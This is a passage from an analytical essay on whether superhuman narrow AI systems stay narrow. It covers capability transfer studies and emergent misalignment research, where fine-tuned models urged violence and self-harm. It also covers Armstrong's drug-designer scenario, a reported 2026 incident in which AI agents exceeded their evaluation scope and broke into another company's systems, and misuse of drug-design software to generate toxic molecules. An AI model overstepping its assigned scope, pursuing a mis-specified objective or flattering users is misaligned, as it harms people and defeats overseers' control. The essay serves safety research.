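Yudkowsky had used the same example in September 2021, in a written conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, to distinguish what a system can do from what it does. Developers might manage to build a program that won't drive blue cars, or a red-car program might never happen to drive one. Either program would still be able to drive a blue car, and a small change in its goal could lead it to do so.

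The example is persuasive because colour makes no difference to driving, but it doesn't show how much any two domains share. Chess openings and the shapes of proteins, for instance, have much less in common. Yudkowsky's evidence for a large overlap came from humans and language models. He said that the human brain has regions for vision and movement but none for designing cars, yet people design cars anyway. He also pointed to GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, which generalized even further than he had argued for in an earlier debate with the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson had expected AI to need separate training in many specific domains.

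However, GPT-3 had learned from text about almost every subject. Its breadth is good evidence that a simple training method can extract general abilities from broad data, but weak evidence that a system gains such abilities by getting better at one thing.

### Deep and shallow patterns

Ngo tested the argument by considering an AI trained only to prove mathematical theorems. He thought it could become far better than any human without having goals about the outside world. Yudkowsky replied that people who don't know what proving theorems involves will think it is more separate from other abilities than it is. Human mathematicians reuse mental abilities that their ancestors needed to make stone tools and deal with one another. An AI that acquired the same abilities through mathematics might therefore be able to apply them to tools and people.

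Yudkowsky and Ngo called such abilities deep problem-solving patterns. One example is setting a subgoal on the way to a larger goal, which helps in a proof as much as in a burglary. A shallow pattern is a memorised regularity that works only on cases close to those it came from. Yudkowsky regarded GPT-3 as an enormous collection of shallow patterns. One can test for them by checking whether a system fails on a problem slightly outside its training, but this is harder than it sounds. Yudkowsky wanted to give the example of a model that can multiply 27 by 18 but cannot find the area of a rectangle measuring 27 metres by 18, but he admitted that Codex, OpenAI's programming model, had shown those two skills to be close together.

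Ngo had several doubts. He said that people tend to lump different abilities together when nobody knows the mechanisms behind them. Yudkowsky agreed that this bias exists, and said that someone who had never heard of eyes and ears would be too quick to assume that any creature that can see can also hear. Ngo also thought that humans became general learners partly because of the bottleneck Pope later described, in which each generation loses most of what the last one learned. AI training lacks this bottleneck, so it may put less pressure on a system to become general. Yudkowsky accepted the point about humans.

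Ngo expected a system to lack traits that its training never rewarded. An agent trained on experiments lasting a few hours or days might lose track of what it was doing after a week, because it had never needed a longer memory. Yudkowsky answered that a language model trained on passages of about 380 tokens (short pieces of text) also worked on passages of about 4,000. Ngo did not find a tenfold increase surprising. The example also involves only a change in length, so it shows little about whether a system would learn a new subject.

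The two disagreed less about mathematics than in the rest of the conversation. Yudkowsky did not rule out a superhuman theorem prover that remained shallow. Developers might prove one very hard theorem, such as the ABC conjecture in number theory, by having a system memorise a vast number of shallow proof patterns through self-play and combining them with a very deep search. The search could be a separate program, like the one around AlphaZero's network, and would not need to reason about itself. He expected skill at proving theorems to generalise to dangerous abilities more slowly than skill at most profitable tasks would.

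He thought science was more dangerous because an AI scientist would have to model the real world to form hypotheses about it. It would also have to plan experiments, which means choosing actions for their consequences. An AI that only analysed data other people had collected would fall somewhere between the theorem prover and the active scientist.

Neither of them had experiments to support his position. Yudkowsky's claim about hidden overlap implies which way people are likely to be wrong, but not by how much. He also said he had had little success explaining the deep patterns to anyone. By his own account, whether a skill carries over to other domains depends on the subject and on how engineers build the system.

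### The argument from novel science

*Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes*, a report on the risks of powerful AI, argues that AI will need to be general to do the work people will want from it. It considers projects on the scale of curing cancer or building the first atomic bomb. People can describe the result they want from such a project, but not the steps, because nobody knows them yet.

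The steps matter because the obstacles are numerous, unforeseeable and unlike one another. A developer can't store a solution to each one in advance, so the AI has to work them out as the obstacles appear. Some solutions require knowledge that nobody has yet. During the Manhattan Project, scientists invented Monte Carlo methods, which use random sampling to estimate quantities too hard to calculate directly. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley could discover how nerve cells carry signals because someone had noticed that certain squids have nerve fibres thick enough to hold an electrode. An AI doing comparable work would have to recognise what it did not know and then learn it.

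If people decided what the AI should learn, the project would slow to roughly the speed of human research, much as Byrnes expects human review to slow it. If they taught the AI whatever it asked for, it would be directing its own learning, though they could still refuse obviously harmful requests.

An AI that met all these demands would be a general reasoner by definition. But the argument is about whole projects in which a single AI supplies every skill. Narrow systems can help with such a project if people supply the other skills. The report describes difficulty as a spectrum, with tasks differing in how novel and diverse their obstacles are. One of its examples, the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, needed no laboratory, and a long search through formal proofs might conceivably have found it, as Yudkowsky imagined for the ABC conjecture.

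### What keeps chess engines and AlphaFold in their domains

The best chess engines have been stronger than every human for many years without acquiring any other skill. Three features of AlphaZero's design explain this. Its chess network receives only the state of the game, so it gets no information about proteins or people. It can output only preferences among moves and an estimate of who will win. Training rewards accuracy in those two outputs, which knowledge of any other subject would not improve. A faster computer lets the program search more positions before each move, which improves its chess but gives it no skill in anything else.

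AlphaFold shows that the same can be true of a scientific problem. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 mainly on protein structures that laboratories had measured and deposited in a public archive. For each protein, the network receives the amino acid sequence and similar sequences from other organisms, which help because two positions that tend to change together over evolution are often in contact in the folded protein. Parts of the network are designed to represent pairs of amino acids and turn those relations into positions in space. Training rewards predicted positions that are close to the measured ones.

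The system generalizes very well within its domain, including to proteins whose structures no laboratory has determined. Biologists had already gathered the data, defined the problem and agreed on how to measure success, so the system never has to choose an experiment or persuade a colleague. It is therefore an example of the intermediate kind of science that Yudkowsky described, in which a system analyses data that others collected. DeepMind's engineers had to redesign and retrain the system before it could also predict how proteins bind to DNA and small molecules.

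In MIRI's edition of his list, Yudkowsky cites AlphaFold 2 to answer critics who had doubted that even a superintelligence could predict how proteins fold without planet-sized computers. The example also counts somewhat against his own side, because predicting how proteins fold turned out not to require general intelligence.

Extending this to every domain is harder. Chess positions and protein structures have a fixed format, and both problems have a clear measure of success. A program meant to be superhuman at persuasion would have to process language, and people can be persuaded through almost anything they care about, so its training data would cover much of human life even if its developers gave it only one task. Network security is somewhere between these cases, because a program could learn a lot from network traffic and code alone, but many attacks also exploit employees' habits.

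### Training a general model on mathematics or code

Developers now often build a specialist system by taking a language model trained on broad text and training it further on one domain. Several studies have measured whether this further training improves the model's other skills.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 openly available models trained for reasoning. Most of those that did well in mathematics did not transfer their gains to other domains. Models trained by reinforcement learning transferred more of their gains than those trained by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate worked solutions.

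The audited models differed in many ways, so the researchers also trained copies of one model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on the same mathematics problems with both methods. Reinforcement learning raised the model's score from 13.0% to 55.7% on a 2024 mathematics competition, from 29.7% to 40.6% on programming, and from 42.6% to 57.7% on difficult science questions. A copy trained to imitate a larger model's step-by-step solutions scored almost as high on the science questions, at 55.9%. But its score for following instructions fell from 69.2% to 42.3%, while the copy trained by reinforcement learning stayed at about 70%.

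A later experiment had less clear results. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained the same Qwen model and Gemma-3-12B-IT, a Google model that already followed instructions, on 48,000 mathematics problems from Huan and colleagues' collection. The table gives some of the scores before and after reinforcement learning, in per cent.

| Skill tested | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
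|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (2024) | 14.3 | 33.1 | 25.9 | 28.4 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.4 | 35.3 | 30.5 | 30.8 |
| Difficult science questions | 42.4 | 47.3 | 38.1 | 35.9 |
| Planning | 54.3 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| Using software tools | 30.9 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
| Following instructions | 66.2 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 68.1 |
| Refusing requests correctly (WildGuardTest) | 74.0 | 66.3 | 77.1 | 75.9 |

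Training on the same mathematical problems made Qwen better at planning and worse at using tools, and had the opposite effect on Gemma. Adding 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training improved its programming further, but its use of tools did not recover. Mathematical training can therefore change other skills considerably, but whether they improve or worsen depends on the model and the task.

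Some of the largest gains that look like transfer may come partly from the model learning to give its answers in a usable form, rather than from better reasoning. Huan and colleagues report that Qwen's planning score rose from 10.7% to 65.4% after training, but Cheng and colleagues measured the same base model at 54.3% on that test. A base model hasn't been trained to answer questions the way users expect, so its score can depend heavily on how researchers prompt it and extract its answers.

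The last row of the table is the most relevant to alignment. After training only on mathematics, both models became slightly or moderately worse at judging which requests to refuse. They also did worse on a second refusal test. Qwen's score fell about as much on WildGuardTest as it did on instruction following, so simple forgetting may explain both declines. The result still resembles the sharp left turn on a very small scale, because the models improved at mathematics while their conduct got worse.

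### How mathematical training affects other subjects

Cheng and colleagues explain these mixed results by treating a model as choosing a strategy, such as simplifying an equation or searching through every possible case, and then carrying it out. Training makes the strategies that worked on mathematics problems more likely, and the preference carries over to other problems that the model represents in a similar way.

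In an idealised version of their theory, training leaves the model with only the most strongly supported strategies, in their original proportions. If S is the set of these surviving strategies and M the set that works on a new problem, the chance of choosing a working strategy after training is

P_after(M) = P_before(S and M) / P_before(S)

Training on mathematics can change a model's chance of solving a programming problem without teaching it a new strategy. Suppose that before this training the model uses strategies A, B and C on the problem with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and that afterwards it uses only A and B, in the same ratio. If only B works, the chance of choosing it rises from 30% to 0.30 / 0.80 = 37.5%. If only C works, the chance of choosing it falls from 20% to zero.

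To look for such a shift in the real Qwen model, the researchers collected 16 answers to each of 240 questions before and after training, and had another AI model group the answers by strategy. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. About 13% of the trained model's answers used a strategy absent from the 16 earlier answers to the same question. Those strategies may have been new, or the untrained model may have used them too rarely for them to appear in 16 samples.

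Results from repeated attempts suggest that much of the ability was present before training. With one attempt per problem, mathematical training roughly doubled Qwen's score on the 2024 competition. With 1,024 attempts, the untrained model solved 90% of the problems at least once, while the trained model solved only 83%. But on BoxNet, a task that the untrained model rarely solved, training raised the share solved within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%.

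Other experiments show that training in one domain sometimes improves performance in others, but not always. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) describes a seven-billion-parameter model that was further trained only on logic puzzles. On a set of very hard mathematics problems, the share it solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 16% to 36%. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025), training on mathematics helped with other mathematics tests but had little effect elsewhere, and the largest models became worse at a logic puzzle. Cheng, Hao and Liu (2025) extended this kind of training to six domains in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* and also found large differences between domains.

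These results fit Yudkowsky's expectation that reasoning skills overlap, since checking one's work and trying another approach help with puzzles, programs and proofs alike. But training in one domain doesn't always help in another, and sometimes hurts. These models, like the self-trained ones in Zhao and colleagues' experiment, had also all learned from broad text beforehand, so their gains can't show that skill in one domain is enough to produce general reasoning.

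### Insecure code and misaligned answers

Training on one domain can also change a general model's conduct in others, and much more severely than in the refusal tests. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 programming requests paired with insecure code. When asked questions unrelated to programming, the model then suggested violence as a way to make money quickly, told users to electrocute themselves and argued for wiping out humanity.

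It did not always do this. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, note that the often-quoted rate of 20% comes from eight questions that the original researchers chose afterwards because the answers were interesting. On the 48 questions they had chosen in advance, the rate was 6%. In the original study's controls, summarised in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), models did not show the effect when trained on secure code, or on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching. The intention implied by the examples therefore seems to have mattered more than the code itself.

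*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025), an OpenAI study, found that training on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects had the same effect. Correct advice on those subjects did not, and subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than absurdly wrong advice. The effect also appeared when the researchers used reinforcement learning to reward o3-mini, a reasoning model, for incorrect answers. They concluded that broad misalignment must be easy for the model to find, because a reward is a single number and contains far less information than a written example.

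It is unclear how common the effect is. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, then trained 12 open models on secure and insecure code, twice each with different random seeds. Insecure code made only two models significantly more misaligned in both runs, and three more in one run. Those two were among the largest, with 235 billion and 671 billion parameters. Larger models were generally more susceptible, which is worrying if future systems are larger still. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tested eight open models on 13 sets of training data. They found that models that misbehaved at similar overall rates could do so in quite different ways, such as in how often they deceived or discriminated. Training on good answers to the same prompts had almost no effect.

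### Why the broad change is easier to learn

In many of its answers, GPT-4o behaved as though it had learned to be malicious. Learning only to write insecure code would have fitted the training data equally well.

To look for an explanation, Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's internal features before and after fine-tuning. They used a sparse autoencoder, which separates a model's internal activity into features that people can try to interpret. One feature, which they called a "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models reduced their misalignment. The model had presumably learned to represent such characters from its original training text. Fine-tuning could then fit all the bad examples by making one existing character more prominent, whereas learning to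 behave badly only in the narrow domain requires an additional rule about when to do so.

Other work supports the idea that the broad lesson is easier to learn. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, cite a finding by Soligo and colleagues that general misalignment is more stable than misalignment confined to one subject, and that models reach it more efficiently. Zhang and colleagues tried several learning-rate schedules to narrow the misalignment of a model trained on risky financial advice, but none made a meaningful difference. They also found that a model's internal response to a question before fine-tuning partly predicted how badly it would answer that question afterwards.

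The explanation is not settled. Domingues and colleagues list two alternatives to the persona account. The model may infer an intention or a context from the data, or the training process itself may cause the effect. Researchers have supported each account with different models and data, so nobody has properly tested them against one another. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) suggests that accidental features of the data may also explain some results. In its experiments, a few good examples at first seemed to realign a misaligned model almost immediately. Much of this effect depended on differences in answer length, and once the researchers evened these out, they could misalign and realign the model repeatedly.

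That finding makes the quick remedies less reassuring. Wang and colleagues used about 200 good examples to remove the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. Schreiber and Goldstein found that the models usually learned the programming task before they became misaligned, so stopping training early preserved 93% of the skill on average. This is good evidence that the skill does not require the misalignment. But under prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, one of the two most susceptible models behaved about as badly after early stopping as after full training. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) likewise finds that after some common fixes, misalignment returns when a prompt resembles the original training data. GPT-4o, for example, gave more misaligned answers when its prompt included a programming template.

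Emergent misalignment has a different cause from the sharp left turn. The models misbehaved because their training examples were bad, not because they had become capable enough to escape their earlier training. It does show that developers can't assume fine-tuning on one subject will affect only that subject. But these models, too, were general from the start. A network trained from scratch only on Python programs would have no villain to imitate and couldn't give advice on making money.

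### Training conditions that favour staying narrow

Whether superhuman skill in one domain brings general reasoning with it seems to depend most on the system's starting point. Every clear case of a superhuman system that stayed narrow began as an untrained network or a program written for one task, while the cases of transfer from mathematics or code involved models that already had broad general knowledge. Giving a general model a narrow task does not remove that knowledge. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity evaluation acted far outside their assigned scope and broke into another company's systems.

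The content of the data also matters, even when a system starts from nothing. A program trained only on e-mail would learn about much of human life. The self-play models of Cowsik and colleagues also suggest that a developer could train a system on what looks like a single domain, such as writing programs, and still give it very general patterns to learn.

Training is less likely to produce broader abilities when a task has a fixed format and an exact score. AlphaFold can improve only by predicting atomic positions more accurately, and its designers chose the data it learned from. If its task had been to cure a disease, it would have had to choose among laboratory experiments, read other people's research and cope with many kinds of failure, and the argument from novel science would then apply to it. Keeping any search in a separate program, as AlphaZero does, may also help keep a system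 narrow, because the network then has less need to learn general methods of planning.

AlphaZero and AlphaFold each meet nearly all of these conditions, so they cannot show which ones are necessary. No experiment described here relaxed the conditions one at a time for a superhuman specialist, for example by adding ordinary text to its training data. Such an experiment would make the red-cars argument much easier to assess.

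Some narrow skills may also be difficult to learn from narrow data. In *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025), researchers trained networks on an artificial task in which complex skills depended on simpler ones. The networks sometimes learned a complex skill only when trained on a wide range of skills, because the simpler ones served as steps towards it. A developer who wants such a skill might train a broad model first and then remove whatever the job does not need. The study found this difficult too, because a skill often does not occupy a separate part of the network that engineers can keep while deleting the rest.

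## How a narrow system could cause catastrophe

Chess engines and AlphaFold became superhuman without becoming general. Other superhuman specialists might be dangerous, because skill in some domains is enough to give a system a great deal of power. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a dangerous AI as one that can make and carry out plans. It must also outperform the best humans on some set of tasks that bring significant power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion, but it doesn't have to be good at everything.

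### Armstrong's drug designer

In August 2014 Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, published a thought experiment about a narrow AI that destroys most of humanity. He credited part of the idea to the philosopher Toby Ord. The AI designs medicines with the goal of reducing human mortality fifty years from now. It has access only to a huge amount of biological and epidemiological research. Its drugs must pass regulatory approval, which it represents as a physical requirement that, for a few years, the people who take a drug do not die of it and become somewhat healthier.

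Suppose the objective is to minimise deaths in the fiftieth year. With 8 billion people and a yearly death rate of 0.8%, 64 million people would die that year. Drugs that halved the death rate would reduce this to 32 million. Shrinking the population to 80 million beforehand would reduce it to 640,000 without making anybody healthier. The best-scoring drug is therefore one that seems beneficial until regulators have approved it and causes sterility or death later. A drug would also score better if its effects spread to people who never took it.

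A narrow AI could cause catastrophe without leaving its field or knowing that its operators exist. Armstrong thought such an AI less threatening than a general one, which could also plan for human countermeasures, but still dangerous enough that researchers should not worry only about general systems. He suspected that hacking, social manipulation or technological research might each be enough for an AI with no other abilities to cause devastation.

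### What the commenters objected to

Several commenters criticized the objective. One said that Armstrong had included something from outside the AI's domain, since a drug designer doesn't need to model the size of the population. This commenter also doubted that anyone would ask for fewer total deaths instead of a lower chance of death for people already alive. Another pointed out that mortality in biostatistics is a rate, deaths divided by population, so a smaller population would not improve it. But a rate is not much safer, because, as someone replied, the AI could kill everyone before the fifty years were up. It could also lower the rate less drastically by causing the people most likely to die in year fifty to die in year forty-nine.

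The dispute continued under Armstrong's follow-up post, *Another type of intelligence explosion*, where a commenter argued that people with an AI that understood biochemistry would ask it for a protein that binds to a certain molecule, not for something as broad as better health. Armstrong answered that the broad goal could be expressed simply, using biochemistry, epidemiology and a possibly flawed measure of health. A reader replied that this measure already assumed a general skill, reasoning about a drug's effects on a real population. That seems too strong, since epidemiologists already forecast deaths with equations that reduce a population to a few numbers. But Armstrong's AI then covers two domains, and the danger comes from connecting them. An AI that scores molecules only on how well they bind has no representation of the population, so it cannot aim to shrink it. The first commenter's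 objection is still a reason to think that sensible developers would not build Armstrong's system.

Another objection was that an AI with no model of human minds cannot hide its plan. Its operators could ask for a full account of what the drug does, see the deaths and change the goal. Armstrong replied that the AI would not have to lie. It could produce the design with a list of estimated improvements, and people might not realise that mortality was lower because everyone was already dead.

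The objection is still strong against the AI he described. That AI has to forecast how many people will be alive in fifty years in order to choose its drug. Its developers could print the forecast beside every design, and they would almost certainly notice a fall to 80 million. This defence would be weaker if the designer were a single neural network that scored drugs directly, because the forecast might not exist in a form people could read.

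Others relied on human review, since a person can check a narrow AI's output before anyone acts on it. In Armstrong's story the regulator is the reviewer, and approves the drug because its harm begins after the trials end. Reviewers who keep rejecting designs they recognise as harmful and asking for another may eventually approve one whose harm they don't recognise. They may also trust the system too much. An article in Communications of the ACM warns that people ascribe too much intelligence to narrow systems and so expect them to work outside their expertise. Review is a good defence only when people can measure the harm before it becomes irreversible.

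### An objective that was wrong from the start

Armstrong's AI pursues the objective its developers gave it, but that objective is wrong. Researchers call this misspecification. It differs from goal misgeneralization, in which the training score is correct, as it was for the CoinRun agent.

A small change to the story would produce goal misgeneralization. Suppose the developers train the AI on simulated patients, reward it for each extra year they live, and always simulate the same number of patients. An AI that aimed for fewer deaths would then do about as well as one that aimed for longer lives. The two aims would lead to different behavior only when the AI's designs began to affect how many people there were.

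Even the original story resembles a sharp left turn in one way. A weaker AI with the same objective could not find a drug with such elaborate delayed effects, so it could raise its score only by making better medicines. Its developers might see years of useful drugs before it became skilled enough to cause a disaster, much like the network defender that eventually learned to weaken its alarm. But the story doesn't illustrate Soares's stronger claim, because the AI's objective was wrong from the start and so it does not lose alignment.

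### Danger in the search for plans

Some researchers think it matters little whether an AI has intentions, because the danger comes from searching for plans powerful enough to do something very hard. In *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, Raemon (2022) reconstructs a conversation about this with the alignment researcher John Wentworth.

Wentworth imagines a list of all possible plans for curing cancer, ranked by how likely they are to work. Most of the plans that might work involve acquiring resources, since money and laboratories help with almost anything. Most ways of acquiring resources are bad for people, because human values are complicated and a plan has to satisfy many extra conditions to respect them. An AI that only wrote plans and never acted on them could therefore still give its operators a lethal one.

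The operators could read each plan and reject the harmful ones, but they might miss some, and they might have to read many plans to find a good one. These two difficulties make each other worse. Suppose every plan is either good or harmful, and the operators approve every good plan and catch 99% of the harmful ones. If the share of good plans falls from one in ten to one in a thousand, the share of approved plans that are harmful rises from about 8% to about 91%.

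Rob Bensinger of MIRI makes a similar argument in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*. He imagines drawing a plan at random, with shorter plans more likely, from all those that would succeed in creating a fast-running computer emulation of a human brain. He thinks that carrying out the plan would very probably kill everyone, and that current machine learning is on course to produce something closer to such a random plan than to one that brilliant humans would write.

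This last claim matters a lot because developers do not sample plans at random. One commenter on the dialogue argued that any way of telling good plans from bad ones can guide the search. Finding one good plan in ten billion takes about 33 yes-or-no distinctions, compared with seven for one in a hundred. Another commenter answered that if only one plan in 100 million is good and each takes ten hours to judge, reviewers would need about 100,000 years to find it. The first replied that reviewers could compare plans and move towards the better ones, as researchers had done to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. This reply is a good one when the comparisons reflect the harm. But reviewers comparing two of Armstrong's drugs might prefer the lethal one, since it would do well in trials.

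Whether a narrow system could cause catastrophe depends largely on which plans its search can reach. In a comment on the dialogue, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz says that chess programs behave as people want because programmers can fully describe the space the programs search. A person who had to win a chess game would buy a copy of Stockfish rather than learn chess, and for a harder task would start by gathering resources. A chess program cannot consider either option.

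Another commenter gave an example of a hard problem that a search could solve safely. With unlimited computing power, someone could try every arrangement of atoms to find the smallest one that works as a simple logic gate. Searching arrangements of 100 atoms should be harmless, but searching very large ones might turn up a design for a computer that is running an AI.

### Difficulty and isolation from the world

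Ngo objected that Wentworth's argument has the same structure whatever the task. He suggested replacing "cure cancer" with a series of tasks, from beating a chess grandmaster to taking over the galaxy. The argument clearly fails for chess, and he was willing to grant it for taking over the galaxy. He asked what makes curing cancer more like taking over the galaxy than like winning at chess.

The commenter DaemonicSigil proposed judging a task by how hard it is and how isolated it is from the real world. Chess is easy and isolated. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture related to prime numbers, is hard but isolated, so a safe system can probably solve it. Founding a billion-dollar company is hard and closely tied to the real world. A special-purpose program might manage it by trading shares very well. But if the company had to sell a real product in a competitive industry, the AI would have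 to outwit its competitors, and from there it is not a big step to realising that it could outwit humans in general.

Ngo asked why the danger should begin at that level of difficulty rather than at half or ten times it. DaemonicSigil admitted that nobody knows the threshold. Ngo hoped that the first AIs to do groundbreaking science would be comparatively bad at taking over the world, just as humans are better at building civilisations than at mathematics. He did not expect these AIs to be narrow by present standards.

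Isolation is easier to assess than difficulty. Garrett Baker, another commenter, suggested two conditions: the system's environment must be small enough for developers to express their goal accurately, and the system must be unable to infer that a larger environment exists. Closed domains such as Go can meet both, because the rules define winning and nothing on the board reveals that a computer is running the program. A search for mathematical proofs can too, if a proof checker judges the results and the system learns only from formal mathematics. A general model searching for the same proofs would fail the second condition, because it already knows about the outside world.

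An open domain such as drug design usually fails the first condition. Developers can express "binds to this molecule" exactly, but not "good for patients over the next fifty years". Open domains also make it harder to rely on a finished plan. Soares comments under *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* that reality is too large and chaotic for an AI to write out every step in advance. A useful plan for a hard task would have to include a reasoner that responds to events, and people would need to align that reasoner. He says a cure for cancer might be an exception, since an enormous amount of fast trial and error might find one.

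### Skills that people supply

A narrow system lacks most of the skills a catastrophe would require, but people may provide them. Armstrong's post *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* includes a simple model of this, which scores a system's social, spatial and scientific intelligence from 0 to 100 and multiplies the three scores to get its power. An all-rounder with 10 in each has a power of 1,000, while a specialist with scores of 100, 5 and 5 has 2,500.

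In this model, a specialist that scores zero in the other two areas has no power. If a human user contributed a 10 in each, the pair would reach 10,000. A commenter similarly argues that even a purely narrow AI becomes dangerous in combination with a person. Armstrong notes that different kinds of intelligence may combine badly. In his example, merging specialists in two different areas produces a system that scores only 21, 21 and 5, and is less powerful than either specialist alone. He invented all these numbers, and a weakness in any area is guaranteed to matter because the model multiplies the scores.

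The model also shows why he worried about a narrow AI that suddenly gains some ability in other domains. If the specialist's two weak scores rose from 5 to 10, its power would quadruple, although it would still be unimpressive in both areas. Developers who tracked only its main skill would not notice the increase. One commenter suggested regularly giving every narrow AI simple tests from many other domains.

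When people supply harmful intentions as well as skills, the result is misuse, which can happen without anything going wrong with the AI's objective. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* describes how researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small drug company, used their drug-design software to look for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. Overnight it produced 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons and many new substances. The researchers did not make or test any of them. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence specialist at George Mason University, cautioned that what seems possible in theory may not be possible in practice, as past weapons programmes had repeatedly found.

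The software was narrow and did what its users asked, so the demonstration is not evidence of a sharp left turn. It does show that a narrow system that finds helpful molecules can find harmful ones equally well, whether the harmful objective comes from a person or from a training error.

### Biology, security and persuasion

Biological design, network security, persuasion and AI research are open domains. For each, the table separates the ways people could misuse a narrow system from the ways the system's own objective could go wrong.

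| Domain | Leading systems in 2026 | Misuse of a narrow system | Error in the system's own objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological design | Specialized design models, increasingly directed by general ones | Someone asks for a harmful design | The score omits a harm that appears later |
| Network security | General models with security tools | Someone attacks a network | The system treats every machine it can reach as a permitted target |
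| Persuasion | General language models | Someone runs a fraud or a propaganda campaign | The system wins agreement or attention at its users' expense |
| AI research | General models that write code and run experiments | Someone builds a dangerous AI deliberately | The system produces a general AI with an objective nobody chose |

Narrow systems matter most in biology, where many leading design tools were trained only on protein or genome data. A harmful organism could spread by itself, so a single design might have worldwide effects. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reports that genome models have generated complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, 16 of which were viable in the laboratory. But no published study has shown an AI designing a new human pathogen that was then validated by experiment. General models are also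 entering the field, and Claude has designed new proteins that worked in laboratory tests.

Most evidence about danger concerns what people can do with general models. In a randomized study of 153 people, access to language models from mid-2025 did not significantly improve novices' ability to complete laboratory tasks. In a 2026 study of computer-based tasks, novices with a language model were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. Chan and colleagues conclude that physical work remains a substantial barrier.

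This barrier protects less against an error in a system's objective than against misuse. A terrorist has to do the laboratory work in secret, whereas the makers of Armstrong's drug would have factories, funding and official approval, because everyone would believe the drug was good. None of the studies tested whether a biological design model might pursue a wrong objective in this way. Chan and colleagues also warn that alignment techniques for general models transfer poorly to biological ones.

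A program that attacks computer networks needs no laboratory, because its output can act directly on the machines that run hospitals, banks and power grids. The leading systems in this field are general models, usually with specialized tools. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a competition in which an AI system found 77% of the weaknesses that the organisers had planted in real software. In November 2025 an AI developer reported that attackers had used its models to automate 80–90% of the work of an intrusion. The safety report, published in February 2026, found no fully autonomous attack in the real world, but the break-in by OpenAI's agents that July made that finding out of date.

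The agents in the July incident were general models that went beyond their assigned scope, so it was not ordinary misuse. A narrow security program could make a similar mistake for a simpler reason. If it trained in a simulation where every machine it could reach was a permitted target, it might learn to attack whatever it can reach. On a real network, that could include a hospital's computers. The program would not need to understand people to do this, and the attack could spread faster than anyone could respond.

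Persuasion could affect almost anything people control, although a highly skilled persuader would probably not be narrow. A simpler narrow system could choose which human-written message each person sees. If it were scored on clicks, it might learn to show people whatever made them angry, without having a concept of anger. This could do serious damage over time, but it would become a catastrophe only if people acted on the messages.

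According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, propagandists already use general AI systems, but researchers know little about how AI manipulation works or whether these systems are equally good at spreading true and false beliefs. People who know a lot about AI are just as likely to be deceived as other people. Training a model to be truthful can instead reward deception that is harder to detect. Much of this evidence concerns misuse, but a system that flatters users because they rate flattery highly has a faulty objective of its own.

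### AI research as a narrow skill

In principle, a very narrow program could do AI research. It could work only with the structure of neural networks and the settings for training them, trying different combinations, training each network on a large collection of text, and keeping the one with the best test score. Such a program would have no model of people and could not hold a conversation. But the network it produces may be able to learn unfamiliar subjects, and then the whole sharp left turn argument applies to that network. Programs that design drugs or attack software differ in this respect, because their products do not normally go on to master other sciences.

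Natural selection, the main example for Soares and Yudkowsky, was also a very narrow process that produced a general reasoner. The imaginary research program ranks networks only by test score, so it would not favor a network without a dangerous objective over an equally high-scoring one that has one.

AI research does not have to produce general systems. In a report for the Future of Humanity Institute, Eric Drexler describes AI research as a collection of services that can develop new services, both narrow and broad, according to human goals. Another Future of Humanity Institute report proposes searching for the most compact program capable of open-ended self-improvement. This would separate learning ability from knowledge, so developers could build superintelligent specialists that know only what their task requires. But the compact program would be a powerful learner, so safety would depend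 on controlling what it learned.

Many specialized AIs together could also be dangerous. A commenter on Armstrong's work imagines an AI that is good only at building other specialized AIs and is terrible at choosing their objectives. Humans might be able to outmanoeuvre one specialized AI because it would have obvious weaknesses, but many with different skills would be much harder to stop.

General models now do much of the automated work in AI research. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes how AI is increasingly helping with AI research and development, which could create a feedback loop. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes several such loops, some of which involve better chips as well as better software. A narrow system that only designed chips could therefore speed up the arrival of a general reasoner, even though people wouldn't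 consider it an AI researcher.

The 2026 paper concludes that growth towards infinity at a fixed date is harder to achieve than recent models suggested, though growth could still be faster than exponential. It draws attention to how long each turn of the loop takes. If each turn doubled some measure of AI capability, a one-year loop would increase it eightfold in three years, while a three-month loop would increase it 4,096-fold. With the shorter loop, developers would also have only three months to find out what each new system was pursuing before it began to build the next.

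## How far keeping systems narrow reduces the risk

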